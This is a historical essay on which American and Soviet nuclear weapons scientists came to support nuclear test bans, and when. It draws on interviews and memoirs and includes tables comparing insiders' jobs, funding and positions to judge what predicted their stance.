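Hecker changed his opinion of the treaty only after he had stopped running a laboratory, and his opinion of testing as a technical method hardly changed. By 2001 he thought the treaty's main effect had been to freeze China's weapons programme, and he would not have resumed American tests even if he could have had six to ten a year. As director, he had deliberately left foreign policy out of his advice, reasoning that a president could hear about it from anyone, but only three people could tell him that the weapons might fail.

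Some of the spending met a real technical need. JASON's scientists judged that the country required a strong stewardship programme whether or not it kept small tests, and the work on plutonium answered a question that nuclear tests could not easily have answered. But a minimum budget that let the laboratories choose much of the spending looks more like a political concession than an estimate of what the weapons needed. The giant laser is the clearest example, because it was needed at least as much to give Livermore a future as to maintain the stockpile.

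The money probably mattered most because it let the directors give a moderate answer safely. In 1978 a ban had threatened their laboratories with decline, and they asked for a short one with the promise of tests afterwards. In 1995 Hecker could admit that tests were not indispensable without putting Los Alamos at risk. The laboratories' acceptance still depends on funding. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, reports that in 2013 senior officials at Los Alamos and Sandia said they saw no need to test as long as stewardship was funded. That may have been an accurate technical judgement, a request for money, or both, and no government has cut the programme deeply enough to show which.

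## Which insiders came to support arms control, and when did they change?

Siegfried Hecker came to see the benefits of the test ban treaty only after he stopped running Los Alamos. Others who had built nuclear weapons, or advised on them with secret clearance, supported a ban decades earlier, some while still in official posts. A few of them had once wanted more tests, but others had disliked the hydrogen bomb from the beginning, so supporting a ban was hardly a change of mind.

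Much of the evidence comes from interviews and memoirs in which these insiders explained, often decades later, how they had reached their views. Their accounts do not always match documents from the time.

| Person | Weapons work | Earlier position | When they supported limits, and their job at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Bethe | Led theory at wartime Los Alamos and later worked on the hydrogen bomb | Opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 | Inside government in 1957 and publicly in 1960, as a Cornell professor and presidential adviser |
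| J. Carson Mark | Led theory at Los Alamos until 1973 | No known opposition to a ban | Probably in 1958, inside government; publicly in 1978, after retiring |
| Richard Garwin | Drew up the design of the first hydrogen device | No known opposition to a ban | Publicly by 1978, as an IBM physicist and government adviser |
| Herbert York | Directed Livermore from 1952 to 1958 | Wanted new and larger weapons | Publicly in 1963, as a university chancellor |
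| George Kistiakowsky | Led the explosives division at wartime Los Alamos | Advised on missiles | Inside government from 1959, as Eisenhower's science adviser |
| Freeman Dyson | Worked on a spaceship driven by nuclear bombs | Argued against a ban in 1960 | Publicly in 1963, as a professor and arms control consultant |
| Theodore Taylor | Designed fission bombs at Los Alamos | Loved the work | From the mid-1960s, at and after the Pentagon |
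| Hugh DeWitt | Theoretical physicist at Livermore | No known opposition to a ban | Publicly in 1983, while at Livermore |
| Ray Kidder | Senior physicist at Livermore | No known opposition to a ban | Publicly in 1987, while at Livermore |
| Andrei Sakharov | Led much of the work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb | Supported the Soviet programme | Inside government from 1958, while designing weapons |

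### Bethe and the early doubters

Bethe had doubts about the hydrogen bomb before he worked on it. He advised against it in 1949 and made his objections public after Truman overruled that advice. *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) covered the scientific, moral and political issues for readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Scientific American also printed a version, but the Atomic Energy Commission made the magazine cut some technical passages and burn 3,000 copies.

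Bethe then went back to Los Alamos and worked on the hydrogen bomb. Garwin and von Hippel (2005) write in *In Memoriam* that he first tried to prove it was impossible. When Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, Bethe led the theoretical work. He told Los Alamos National Laboratory that if the bomb could be built, the Soviets could and would build it too. He also explained, more personally, that somebody else would do the work if he did not, and that by staying around Los Alamos he might still be "a force for disarmament". He added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

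That hope of influence came true in this case, though it is also a common excuse for staying in a job one has doubts about. Bethe's 1972 interview, *Hans Bethe*, describes how he joined a secret committee that worked out from debris and other signals what the Soviets had tested. Few people knew more about detection than he did, and at the end of 1957 he proposed that the White House science committee's new disarmament panel look at a test ban. This led to the study he chaired in 1958. His memory of the study is not fully reliable. He recalled that the two Defense Department members refused to sign its report, but the report records that everyone on the panel agreed.

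Bethe argued for a test ban inside the government for more than two years, and afterwards thought he had argued badly. He felt that opponents' arguments about hiding tests had persuaded him too easily. In the spring of 1960 he told a congressional hearing that a network could catch all important explosions even if the Soviets used large cavities, but that it would need 600 stations. He meant to reassure people, but the newspapers focused on the number, and he decided he had done the ban more harm than good.

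After the Soviets shot down the U-2 and the talks stalled, Bethe concluded that the argument inside government was lost and that he should at least put the case on record. He approached the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann, who asked for background notes. Bethe sent about twenty pages. Lippmann liked them so much that he declined to write the article himself and helped Bethe publish one in The Atlantic.

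Going public did Bethe very little harm. It annoyed some military members of the committee on foreign tests, but the committee needed him, and Los Alamos was used to him and kept him as a consultant. His main salary came from Cornell. He also spent up to 60 days a year advising Avco, which was developing the heat-resistant vehicles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, and he said openly that he had started consulting partly for the money. So he earned a fair amount from the arms race, though little of it depended on nuclear tests.

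Secrecy constrained Bethe more than money did. In 1967 he wrote a talk against missile defence and sent it to the Defense Department for clearance. The department held it until three days before he was due to speak. John Foster, the former Livermore director who had testified against the 1963 treaty, released it with some cuts that Bethe was happy to make.

Bethe's largest change of mind may have come in old age. According to an American Scientist review of a book by the historian Silvan Schweber, Bethe had believed that scientists could refuse weapons work individually but had no right to refuse it collectively. At Los Alamos in 1995, aged 88, he called on all scientists in all countries to stop developing and making nuclear weapons.

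Mark left much less of a record of his reasons. The Atomic Energy Commission heard in January 1958 that he would be on the detection panel, and Bethe recalled that the panel's Los Alamos members on the whole favoured a ban, while its Livermore members opposed one. If this is right, Mark was sympathetic to a ban twenty years before he signed the 1978 letter to Carter, while he was running the division that calculated how the weapons would behave. But this is one man's recollection of a group, and Mark took a public stand only after he had retired.

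Garwin was a 23-year-old summer visitor to Los Alamos in 1951 when Teller asked him to turn the new idea for a hydrogen bomb into something engineers could build. He joined IBM the next year and stayed for most of his career. The American Institute of Physics quotes him saying in 1984 that the world would be better "if the hydrogen bomb had never existed", though he had expected it to be used only for deterrence. There is no sign of a sudden conversion. In *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 22, 2004*, the interviewer says Garwin told her that an outside commission introduced him to a circle of scientists around Harvard and MIT, including Kistiakowsky, who were trying to influence policy. York had never heard the story but found it entirely plausible.

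Garwin kept working on weapons problems. The Nevada Test Site Oral History Project lists his work on test ban verification and on locks to prevent the unauthorised use of American weapons in Europe. He was also willing to embarrass the presidents he advised. His testimony against a supersonic airliner that Richard Nixon wanted helped turn Nixon against the White House science committee, which Nixon abolished in 1973. Garwin lost a channel to the president, but he kept his job at IBM and continued to advise the government. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Richard Garwin, Eminent Physicist and Longtime Board Member, Passes Away*, he pressed strenuously for the United States to ratify the comprehensive ban.

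Opposing the hydrogen bomb did not always lead to supporting a test ban. At a public lecture York gave in 2005, an audience member recalled a dinner shortly before Oppenheimer's death at which Oppenheimer said that testing was too important to give up completely. York was surprised but could believe it.

### York's gradual change

York began as an obedient student of Ernest Lawrence. In *Lecture by Herbert F. York*, York (2005) recalled going to hear Oppenheimer speak on the arms race after the war. Whenever he dared to mention it, Lawrence told him to keep his nose to the grindstone. "And I did," York said. A few years later he was running Livermore, where he and his colleagues believed that great breakthroughs in weapons design lay ahead. Eisenhower rejected some of the weapons York proposed.

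York joined the White House science committee in late 1957 and moved to the Pentagon in 1958, where he soon ran all its research and engineering. He later agreed that the Eisenhower years had shaped his thinking on arms control ever since. He had been responsible for producing better bombs at Livermore, but in Washington he could see how many the country already had. He said that he and Eisenhower tried to bring the excess under control and did not do a very good job.

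York's recollections of his views on a test ban in those years are hard to reconcile. In *Reflections on a Career in Physics*, York (2003) said that the rest of the science committee voted that a ban was in the national interest, while he held back because he did not think scientists should decide that. Someone told him, "You're all we've got." A few months later, in *Interview with Herbert F. York*, York (2004) said he had already been telling the government in Eisenhower's time that the country would be safe under a ban. Perhaps he thought a ban was technically safe but would not say that the country should have one. The one document from the time, a 1958 report he signed with Bethe, fits this reading because it described monitoring as practical and left the decision to others.

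York left Washington in 1961, after a heart attack and a change of administration, and became the first chancellor of the University of California's new campus in San Diego. He testified for the partial ban two years later, when he no longer had a laboratory or a Pentagon post to protect. A colleague who worked with him in the 1990s wrote in Arms Control Wonk (2011) that the more distance York gained from weapons work, the more he wanted a complete end to testing.

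York gave his fullest reasons in *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 18, 2004*. People with no experience had designed every country's first atomic bomb, he said, and every one had worked. Testing made bombs light and slender enough to put many on one missile, but he argued that a country needed such bombs mainly because its rivals had them. He also thought that nothing could convince an enemy that American weapons would fail. The first argument is a little weaker now, because North Korea's first test, two years after the interview, yielded less than a kiloton and was probably a partial failure. York also admitted that the early bombs were crude, which is much of what the laboratories would have said in reply.

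Some of these reasons came later than the change they are supposed to explain. York said he had stopped believing in coming breakthroughs by about twenty years after Livermore opened, or the early 1970s, but he had supported the 1963 treaty long before then. A more likely influence was his confidence that the Cold War would eventually end well, since someone who believes this has less need of each new weapon. He thought this confidence set him apart from the hawks.

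York never supported a comprehensive ban as firmly as his later reputation suggests. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, asked him about a letter in which Bradbury and Garwin had said the country could maintain its weapons without tests. York replied that they were right technically but that a ban would be unstable, because the people responsible for national security could not tolerate the doubts it would raise and would eventually demand new tests. Only York's own interviews describe this reply. He dated it to 1977, about a year before his appointment as test ban negotiator. He may have had the year wrong, because Bradbury and Garwin's public letter is from August 1978 and York took over the delegation in 1979.

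The reply alarmed Kistiakowsky and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which disliked having a negotiator who doubted that the treaty would last. York had also tried to interest the Pentagon in a quota of perhaps three tests a year, but he found that nobody wanted it. Those who wanted tests thought a quota was as much of a nuisance as a ban, and supporters of a ban considered it weak.

Herbert York defended weapons designers to his pacifist friends as honest people with particular experiences and responsibilities. That makes "antinuclear activist" a poor description of him, though The Week's obituary, *Herbert York*, says he spent the rest of his life as one from the 1960s. On one important question, the hydrogen bomb, he even moved the other way. His 1976 book *The Advisors* argued that the United States could have held back from building it. By 2004 he thought restraint would probably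 have made things worse, because Americans would have reacted so frantically if the Soviets had built one first. York seems to have suffered little for coming to support arms control, and Livermore later named a fellowship after him.

### Kistiakowsky and the limits of working inside

Kistiakowsky's background made him an unlikely supporter of arms control. He was born in Kiev in 1900 and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, fought in the anti-communist White Army after the Russian Revolution. At Los Alamos he worked on the explosives that squeezed the plutonium in the first bomb. During the 1950s he helped the government develop long-range missiles.

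Kistiakowsky's views changed while he was in office. As Eisenhower's science adviser from July 1959, he had to judge the competing claims about detection that the Commission, the Pentagon and the scientists brought to the White House. He helped devise the American proposal of early 1960 for a seismic threshold. He published his diary in 1976 as *A Scientist at the White House*, so the evidence for his change is better than for York's, though he chose what to print. Bethe thought the science committee had even more influence under Kistiakowsky than under Killian, and credited Eisenhower for working so well with a man who was so little of an administrator.

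Kistiakowsky was back at Harvard but still on the committee when he testified for the 1963 treaty. RASA-USA's *A Russian-born American defense leader* reports that he resigned all his government positions in 1968 in protest against the Vietnam War. He gave up his access by choice, and he still had his Harvard professorship.

After that he lost faith in advising. The Christian Science Monitor's *An A-bomb inventor who campaigns for arm control* describes him promoting a mass movement against nuclear war in his eighties. He gave his last known interview in October 1982, while very ill with cancer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Military Hardware Should Not Be Our Policy* (1982). He died that December. The Crimson's *Unfinished Business* (1982), published after his death, quotes his parting advice in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to forget official channels and concentrate "on organizing".

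Isidor Rabi had made the opposite choice. He succeeded his close friend Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1952 and stayed on after the Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, even though he shared the views that had helped to ruin Oppenheimer. York heard him explain that resigning would have earned him three lines in The New York Times and ended his influence. York was not sure he was right. But in 1957 Rabi was in Eisenhower's office arguing for an end to tests, which he could not have done if he had resigned and stayed away.

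### Dyson, Taylor and the bomb-powered spaceship

Freeman Dyson's reversal is the clearest, and he had an obvious interest in the side he started on, because a test ban would kill Orion, a project to build a spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions. A group at General Atomic, a company in San Diego, began designing the ship in 1957. George Dyson (2001), Freeman's son, names Theodore Taylor as the group's leader. In *Death of a Project* (1965), Freeman Dyson explained that the ship would carry a large supply of bombs and throw them out behind it one at a time.

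In April 1960 Foreign Affairs published Dyson's *The future development of nuclear weapons*, which argued against a ban. He had recently worked briefly at Livermore on bombs that would use fusion without a fission trigger. He thought these were coming, and that a country that gave up developing them might end up like the Polish army of 1939, on horseback against tanks. Such bombs would also have made Orion much cleaner. No country is publicly known to have built one, and Dyson disowned the article in his memoirs.

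By his own account, Freeman Dyson spent part of 1962 and 1963 working for the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he looked at how the number of nuclear tests had grown. He concluded that each test raised new questions that took two more tests to answer, and those two led to four. In Retro Report's *Freeman Dyson*, he said he saw that this made no sense and was converted "in one moment", like St Paul.

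The American totals up to then fit his idea fairly well. The United States had carried out 22 tests by the end of 1951, 49 by the end of 1954 and 117 by the end of 1957, so the total more than doubled every three years. But after the partial ban the country settled into about 45 tests a year, so either the questions stopped multiplying or the government stopped paying for enough tests to answer them all.

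Dyson testified for the treaty in 1963 on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists. In *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he said that when he had to choose between the ban and Orion he "clearly chose the test ban". He gave up a project he loved, but not his living, since he had returned to his professorship at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1959. The only source for his sudden conversion is his own account, given many years later. But his earlier article and his testimony are both on record, so he certainly changed sides within about three years.

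Taylor's change took longer and went further. At Los Alamos he had designed the largest pure fission bomb the United States ever tested. Its yield in the 1952 test was half a megaton. York credited the bomb to Bethe, who had wanted a big fission bomb as an alternative to the hydrogen bomb, but Taylor did the detailed design. He called it the Super Oralloy Bomb, or SOB, after the enriched uranium inside it. Taylor told the historian Richard Rhodes that designers became very possessive about their bombs. When Rhodes suggested that he sometimes had to think of a use for a design after inventing it, Taylor agreed, and the use he had thought of for this bomb was against massed Chinese troops.

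Taylor grew disillusioned after leaving Orion for a senior post at the Defense Atomic Support Agency, the Pentagon office that studied the effects of nuclear weapons. Sheff writes in *Theodore B. Taylor* that he managed a budget of about $100 million a year there and read highly classified documents, which left him terrified about the arms race and about terrorists getting hold of nuclear material. So greater access to secrets changed his mind. He left the government, spent years warning that nuclear materials were badly guarded, and by the 1980s was working with Soviet scientists on disarmament. The main evidence for his change of mind is his own testimony, including *Changes of Heart* (1986), a draft memoir, but the jobs he left and the causes he took up are consistent with it.

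### How the laboratories treated dissenters

DeWitt and Kidder spoke out while they were still employed at Livermore. DeWitt had been on its staff for 26 years when he wrote a 1983 Physics Today article calling for an end to opposition to a comprehensive test ban. He argued, as many outsiders did, that a ban would slow the development of new weapons and make nuclear war less likely. His speciality was the theory of hot, dense, electrically charged gases, so he could do good work without designing bombs. He worked at Livermore until 1996 and then kept a visiting position (Gould 2014, *Hugh Edgar DeWitt*), so he did not lose his job over the article, but it may have hurt his career in smaller ways, such as missed promotions.

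Kidder was harder to ignore because he contradicted his own managers on their main subject. He also had some protection, since members of Congress had asked for a study. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder* lists three reports from between 1987 and 1991, all with Livermore report numbers. In the last two, he estimated how many tests the laboratories would need to make existing weapons safer, so he was willing to consider some tests if they had a definite purpose.

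Roy Woodruff fared worse than DeWitt and Kidder, although he supported testing. He resigned as head of Livermore's weapons work over Teller's claims for the X-ray laser, and the laboratory moved him to a small, windowless office that colleagues nicknamed "Gorky West", after the city where the Soviet government was then holding Sakharov. He complained to the University of California, which took his side, and the laboratory gave him a better job in treaty verification. Woodruff had challenged what the laboratory was telling the president about a favourite project, whereas DeWitt and Kidder were known dissenters whose opinions nobody would mistake for the laboratory's.

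Officials openly disliked public disagreement. In July 1988 the energy secretary, John Herrington, visited Livermore and discussed the Woodruff affair. A reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times' *A Gag on Science* quotes him as favouring "freedom of expression within the laboratory" but not scientists taking opposite sides in public if that would damage it. On a question like a test ban, this would have kept the scientists' disagreement from Congress, which had to decide and relied on the laboratories for facts.

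A later case at Los Alamos ended more harshly. James Doyle, a political scientist there, published an article in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons, a goal the president had endorsed. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reports that security officials said the article contained secrets, although the laboratory's reviewers had already declared it unclassified. Doyle lost some pay and his clearance, and then his job. Physics Today's *Ernest Moniz asked to intervene in firing of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014) describes the firing as following a procedural dispute, while the Federation of American Scientists called it retaliation. Doyle was easier to replace than an experienced weapons physicist.

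### Sakharov

Sakharov had far more to fear than any of the Americans, yet he argued with his government about tests for years while designing its bombs. In 1958, the year he published his estimate of deaths from fallout, he persuaded Igor Kurchatov to ask Khrushchev not to resume testing, but Khrushchev refused.

Sakharov's memoirs are the main source for the later clashes. In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of leading weapons scientists that tests would start again that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note saying this would help the Americans and endanger the test ban talks. At dinner, Khrushchev told him in front of everyone to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work on the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, and the following year the state gave him its highest civilian honour for the third time.

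In September 1962 Sakharov learned that the two Soviet weapons laboratories were each about to test a large bomb of much the same kind. The laboratories were rivals, like Los Alamos and Livermore, and neither wanted to give up its test. Sakharov had estimated how many people fallout would kill, and he saw a duplicate test as pointless killing. He appealed to the minister in charge and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the second test went ahead. He wrote that he put his head down on his desk and wept.

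Sakharov had more success with the partial ban. In 1962 a colleague, Viktor Adamsky, suggested reviving the Western idea of a treaty that left out underground tests. Sakharov took the suggestion to the minister, who later told him that Khrushchev was interested. Adamsky also described the episode in print, so Sakharov is not the only source. But Eisenhower had proposed such a treaty in 1959, Western governments had offered one again in August 1962, and Khrushchev had his own political reasons to accept. The scientists may have made it easier for him to agree, but it is hard to credit them with more.

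The Soviet government tolerated Sakharov's objections to nuclear tests as long as he made them in private. He kept his weapons job for five years after the treaty, then lost it in 1968 when his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the government took away his honours and sent him to Gorky for almost seven years.

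## What predicted which side an insider took?

Most of the Americans who came to support a test ban earned their living at a university or a company. This can help explain their support only if the ban's opponents were less likely to have such jobs.

The table below covers 22 insiders: nine who argued against ending tests, nine who argued for it, and four who fit neither group. The sample is small and far from random, because these people testified, published or advised presidents, while most weapons scientists never took a public position. Picking nine from each side also hides how one-sided opinion in the laboratories may have been.

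Each row describes the person's situation in the year shown, when his position on test bans is well documented. Work for the Atomic Energy Commission or the Energy Department does not count as an earlier government post, because those agencies paid for the laboratories.

| Person and year | Job | Main laboratory | Paid by | Earlier White House, Pentagon or arms control post | Earlier view of the Soviet Union | Position on bans |
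|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Teller, 1957 | Senior physicist, soon director | Livermore | Livermore | No | Deep distrust | Against partial and comprehensive bans |
| Albert Latter, 1958 | Physicist | Adviser to Livermore | RAND | No | Unknown | Against a comprehensive ban |
| John Foster, 1963 | Director | Livermore | Livermore | No | Unknown | Against partial and comprehensive bans |
| Harold Agnew, 1978 | Director | Los Alamos | Los Alamos | Yes | Hawkish (said later) | Against Carter's ban |
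| Roger Batzel, 1978 | Director | Livermore | Livermore | No | Unknown | Against Carter's ban |
| Donald Kerr, 1978 | Head of weapons programmes | Los Alamos | Energy Department | No | Unknown | Against Carter's ban |
| George Miller, 1987 | Manager | Livermore | Livermore | No | Unknown | Against a comprehensive ban |
| Robert Barker, 1999 | Former Pentagon official | Livermore | Unclear | Yes | Unknown | Against the 1996 treaty |
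| Paul Robinson, 1999 | Director | Los Alamos, then Sandia | Sandia | Yes | Unknown | Against the 1996 treaty |
| Harold Brown, 1963 | Head of Pentagon research | Livermore | Defense Department | Yes | Unknown | For the partial ban; wanted limited tests under Carter's |
| Michael May, 1965–71 | Director | Livermore | Livermore | Later | Unknown | Unclear |
| Siegfried Hecker, 1995 | Director | Los Alamos | Los Alamos | No | Unknown | Accepted a comprehensive ban; supported it after leaving |
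| Bruce Tarter, 1999 | Director | Livermore | Livermore | No | Unknown | Conditional on the 1996 treaty |
| Hans Bethe, 1960 | Professor | Los Alamos | Cornell | Yes | Expected it to match American weapons | For a comprehensive ban |
| George Kistiakowsky, 1963 | Professor | Los Alamos | Harvard | Yes | Had fought the Bolsheviks | For partial and comprehensive bans |
| Herbert York, 1963 | University chancellor | Livermore | University of California, San Diego | Yes | Expected the Cold War to end well (said later) | For the partial ban; for a comprehensive one, with doubts |
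| Norris Bradbury, 1963 | Director | Los Alamos | Los Alamos | No | Unknown | For the partial ban; for Carter's after retiring |
| Freeman Dyson, 1963 | Professor | Livermore, briefly | Institute for Advanced Study | Yes | Feared a Soviet lead | Against a comprehensive ban in 1960; for the partial one |
| J. Carson Mark, 1978 | Retired | Los Alamos | Pension | No | Unknown | For Carter's ban |
| Richard Garwin, 1978 | Physicist | Los Alamos, as a consultant | IBM | Yes | Unknown | For Carter's ban and the 1996 treaty |
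| Hugh DeWitt, 1983 | Physicist | Livermore | Livermore | No | Unknown | For a comprehensive ban |
| Ray Kidder, 1987 | Physicist | Livermore | Livermore | No | Unknown | Judged tests unnecessary, later argued for ending them |

Some of these entries could reasonably be classified differently. Mark appears as retired because he took a public stand only in 1978, but if Bethe remembered correctly, Mark favoured a ban twenty years earlier, while Los Alamos was paying him. Dyson counts as a supporter because that was his later position. York also counts as one, though he privately doubted that a comprehensive ban would last. Latter counts as an outsider to the laboratories, though he advised Livermore, and RAND relied largely on Air Force contracts.

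Leaving out the four men in neither group, the two camps compare as follows, with the best-supported predictors first.

| Predictor | Opponents (of 9) | Supporters (of 9) | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed a weapons laboratory at the time | 4 | 1 | Strong for comprehensive bans, weak for the partial one |
| Drew his pay from a laboratory or the department that funded it | 7 | 3 | Moderate |
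| Had friends or mentors on that side | Not counted | Not counted | Suggestive |
| Had held a White House, Pentagon or arms control post | 3 | 5 | Weak |
| Worked mainly at Livermore | 5 | 3 | Weak |
| Had shown distrust of the Soviet Union | 2 (7 unknown) | 2 (5 unknown) | Too thin to judge |

Even if these 18 people were a random sample, a gap as large as the one for pay would turn up by chance about 15% of the time. The counts are therefore mainly useful for finding cases to examine closely.

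### Directors, and what each treaty would cost them

Thirteen people directed Los Alamos or Livermore between 1952 and 1999. None seems to have publicly urged the government to adopt a comprehensive ban while in the job. This is better evidence than the counts above because it covers every director. At least three, York, Bradbury and Hecker, supported such a ban after they left. Hecker, by then at Stanford, argues in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Sig Hecker* that ratifying the treaty would help American security.

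Bradbury supported the 1963 treaty while running Los Alamos, but that treaty let his laboratory go on testing underground. It was 1978, eight years after he retired, before he endorsed a ban that would have stopped its tests. How much a treaty would restrict the laboratory therefore predicts a serving director's position better than his job title does. But it doesn't explain why Foster, who held the same kind of post in 1963, opposed the treaty Bradbury supported.

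Leaving the post did not change everyone's view either. Foster left in 1965, spent eight years running research at the Pentagon, moved to industry and continued to oppose a comprehensive ban. Teller's case is weaker evidence because he kept working at Livermore for years after giving up the directorship in 1960.

Robinson's position is the hardest to explain by a laboratory's interests. Sandia, which he directed, had less to lose from a ban than Los Alamos or Livermore, yet he was the most hostile to it of the three directors in 1999. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999), he explained that Sandia used nuclear tests mainly to see whether its parts would survive the radiation and shock of other nuclear explosions. For the newest submarine warhead, it had carried out six such tests underground and more than 1,000 radiation tests above ground. He did not expect a permanent ban to cause "grave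 difficulties" for Sandia's own work under the conditions of the time, provided it had enough money for staff and simulators. His objections concerned the nuclear explosives that other laboratories designed. He had run the weapons programme at Los Alamos in the early 1980s, and loyalty to that laboratory may have influenced him more than his position at Sandia, but nothing in his testimony proves it.

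The directors' pattern also has an innocent explanation. Hecker thought a director should advise the president only on whether the weapons would work, whatever he privately thought about the treaty. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he described a similar change in General Shalikashvili. Hecker thought Shalikashvili was more reluctant when he accepted the ban in 1995, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, than five years later, when he had retired, reviewed the treaty for Clinton and recommended it. Shalikashvili had never had a laboratory to protect, so perhaps anyone responsible for nuclear weapons thinks hardest about how they might fail, and finds it easier to weigh other things once someone else is responsible.

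May's career seems to fit the same pattern, but it is weaker evidence. After directing Livermore, he joined the American delegation to the strategic arms talks in the 1970s and later co-directed Stanford's centre for security and arms control. Hecker co-directed the same centre from 2007 to 2012, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *Dr. Siegfried S. Hecker*. But someone can negotiate limits on missiles and still want to test warheads, and May's views on the successive test bans are not clear enough to code.

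### Who paid the salary

Seven of the nine opponents depended on a laboratory or the Energy Department for their pay, compared with three of the nine supporters. Recoding the doubtful cases does not reverse the gap. The supporters' number rises to four if Mark counts as a laboratory employee, and the opponents' rises to nine if Latter and Barker do.

The two groups gave evidence on the same day, 7 October 1999. While the laboratory directors were before the Senate Armed Services Committee, Garwin (1999), in *Testimony in Support of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, spoke for the treaty at the Foreign Relations Committee. He had retired from IBM and held a fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations. Barker (1999), in *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker*, addressed the Armed Services Committee on the risks of relying on stewardship alone. Senators choose witnesses partly for what they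 expect them to say, so a hearing exaggerates any link between a witness's employer and his opinion.

It is also hard to tell whether a professor supported a ban because he had nothing to lose or became a professor because he disliked making bombs. Garwin's case suggests that independence was a cause, since he moved to IBM in 1952, long before his public stand, and kept working on weapons problems for decades. Dyson's case is evidence against this, since he had the same secure professorship in Princeton when he attacked a test ban in 1960 and when he defended one in 1963. In between, he had spent time at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and given up on his bomb-powered spaceship.

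Kidder and DeWitt show that scientists could dissent while drawing a laboratory salary, but neither managed the weapons programme or had to ask Congress for its budget.

### Friends and mentors

The sides in the test ban dispute had partly formed before it began. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* describes how revoking Oppenheimer's clearance deepened a split that arguments over disarmament and a test ban then widened. Bethe and Bradbury, who had testified for Oppenheimer in 1954, later supported a test ban, while Teller, who had testified against him, opposed one. But the mathematician John von Neumann also defended Oppenheimer, then joined the Atomic Energy Commission and supported its tests.

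Personal ties seem to have mattered in some individual cases. Lawrence told the young York to ignore the arms race, and York later fell in with Rabi, Bethe and Kistiakowsky on the White House science committee. Hecker said he remembered Sidney Drell's advice about honest answers when Shalikashvili questioned him. He also often thought of a conversation with Stirling Colgate, a physicist friend who had worked at both Livermore and Los Alamos. Colgate asked whether he believed Israel had bombs, whether it had tested them and whether they worked. Hecker thought Israel had tested once at most, but he was sure the bombs worked because the Israelis had clever people. The conversation helped persuade him that keeping good scientists mattered more than an occasional test.

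Still, people often choose friends who already agree with them. Teller asked Garwin to work on the design of the hydrogen bomb, and he and Bethe had been close friends in the 1930s, but neither man stayed on Teller's side. A fair test would need a record of who knew whom before anyone had an opinion about testing, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

### War plans and diplomacy

Working at the Pentagon plausibly changed some insiders' views of the arms race, but others worked there without changing sides. York and Theodore Taylor both said it had changed theirs, since they could see how many weapons the country already had. York, Brown and Foster had all directed Livermore, and they ran Pentagon research one after another from 1958 to 1973. York and Brown supported the 1963 treaty. Foster had opposed it before he got the job, and he did not come to support a comprehensive ban during his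 eight years there. Barker served three defence secretaries as their expert on nuclear weapons and afterwards criticised the 1996 treaty.

Experience in arms control diplomacy was no more reliable a predictor. Agnew chaired the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory committee from 1974 to 1978, and in 1978 he urged Carter not to stop testing. Robinson led the American delegation that negotiated inspections and measurements for the treaty capping underground tests at 150 kilotons. He was proud of the result, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1990.

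Robinson's experience had taught him a good deal about verification, but his success may have made him more sceptical of a total ban. Under the 150-kiloton treaty, inspectors had to measure explosions that both countries openly carried out. Under a comprehensive ban, they would have to make sure that nobody had secretly set off a very small one, which he thought impossible. He also doubted that the ban would lead to disarmament or stop a determined country from building a simple bomb, since South Africa had built one without a test. He did not support the ban, but he conceded that a shared rule against testing might slow the growth of major new arsenals.

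Hecker and Robinson had both been senior managers at Los Alamos in the 1980s, and both worked with the Soviets to measure the two countries' nuclear tests. Hecker came to value that cooperation highly, but he still would not promote a test ban in 1995, seven years after the joint experiment.

The count also depends on which presidents the insiders served under. Bethe, York and Kistiakowsky advised Eisenhower when he was looking for a way to stop testing. An official who joined the government under Reagan had different colleagues and heard different arguments. Five supporters and three opponents had held such posts before taking the positions in the table, and that small difference may reflect who was president when they served.

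### Beliefs about the Soviet Union

Someone who expected the Soviets to cheat had an obvious reason to oppose a ban. Teller was born in Hungary, where his mother and sister lived under communist rule until 1959, and his distrust of Moscow was well known before the test ban debate. According to Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, the first weapons designer Hugh Gusterson interviewed at Livermore had escaped from North Korea as a young man and wanted to help fight communism.

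Kistiakowsky had fought against the Soviet government as a young man and had a better personal reason to hate it than either of them, but he became one of the strongest supporters of a ban. A person could consider the Soviets ruthless and still think a treaty served American interests, particularly if the United States was ahead.

There is no clear record of what 16 of the 22 people in the table thought of the Soviet Union before they took a position on testing. Their statements during the dispute are weak evidence, because a scientist who already opposed a ban had good reason to stress Soviet cheating. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 offers a rough test. If fear of Moscow had been the main reason for opposing a ban, opposition should have faded afterwards. Some of it did, but Robinson still opposed the treaty even though he thought a Soviet-style attack had become less likely. By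 then he was worried mainly about ageing weapons and the loss of people who understood them.

### Livermore or Los Alamos

Livermore had a more hawkish reputation than Los Alamos, and Bethe remembered the Livermore members of the 1958 panel as opposing a ban and the Los Alamos members as favouring one. Five of the nine opponents in the table worked mainly at Livermore, but so did York, Kidder and DeWitt, who took the other side.

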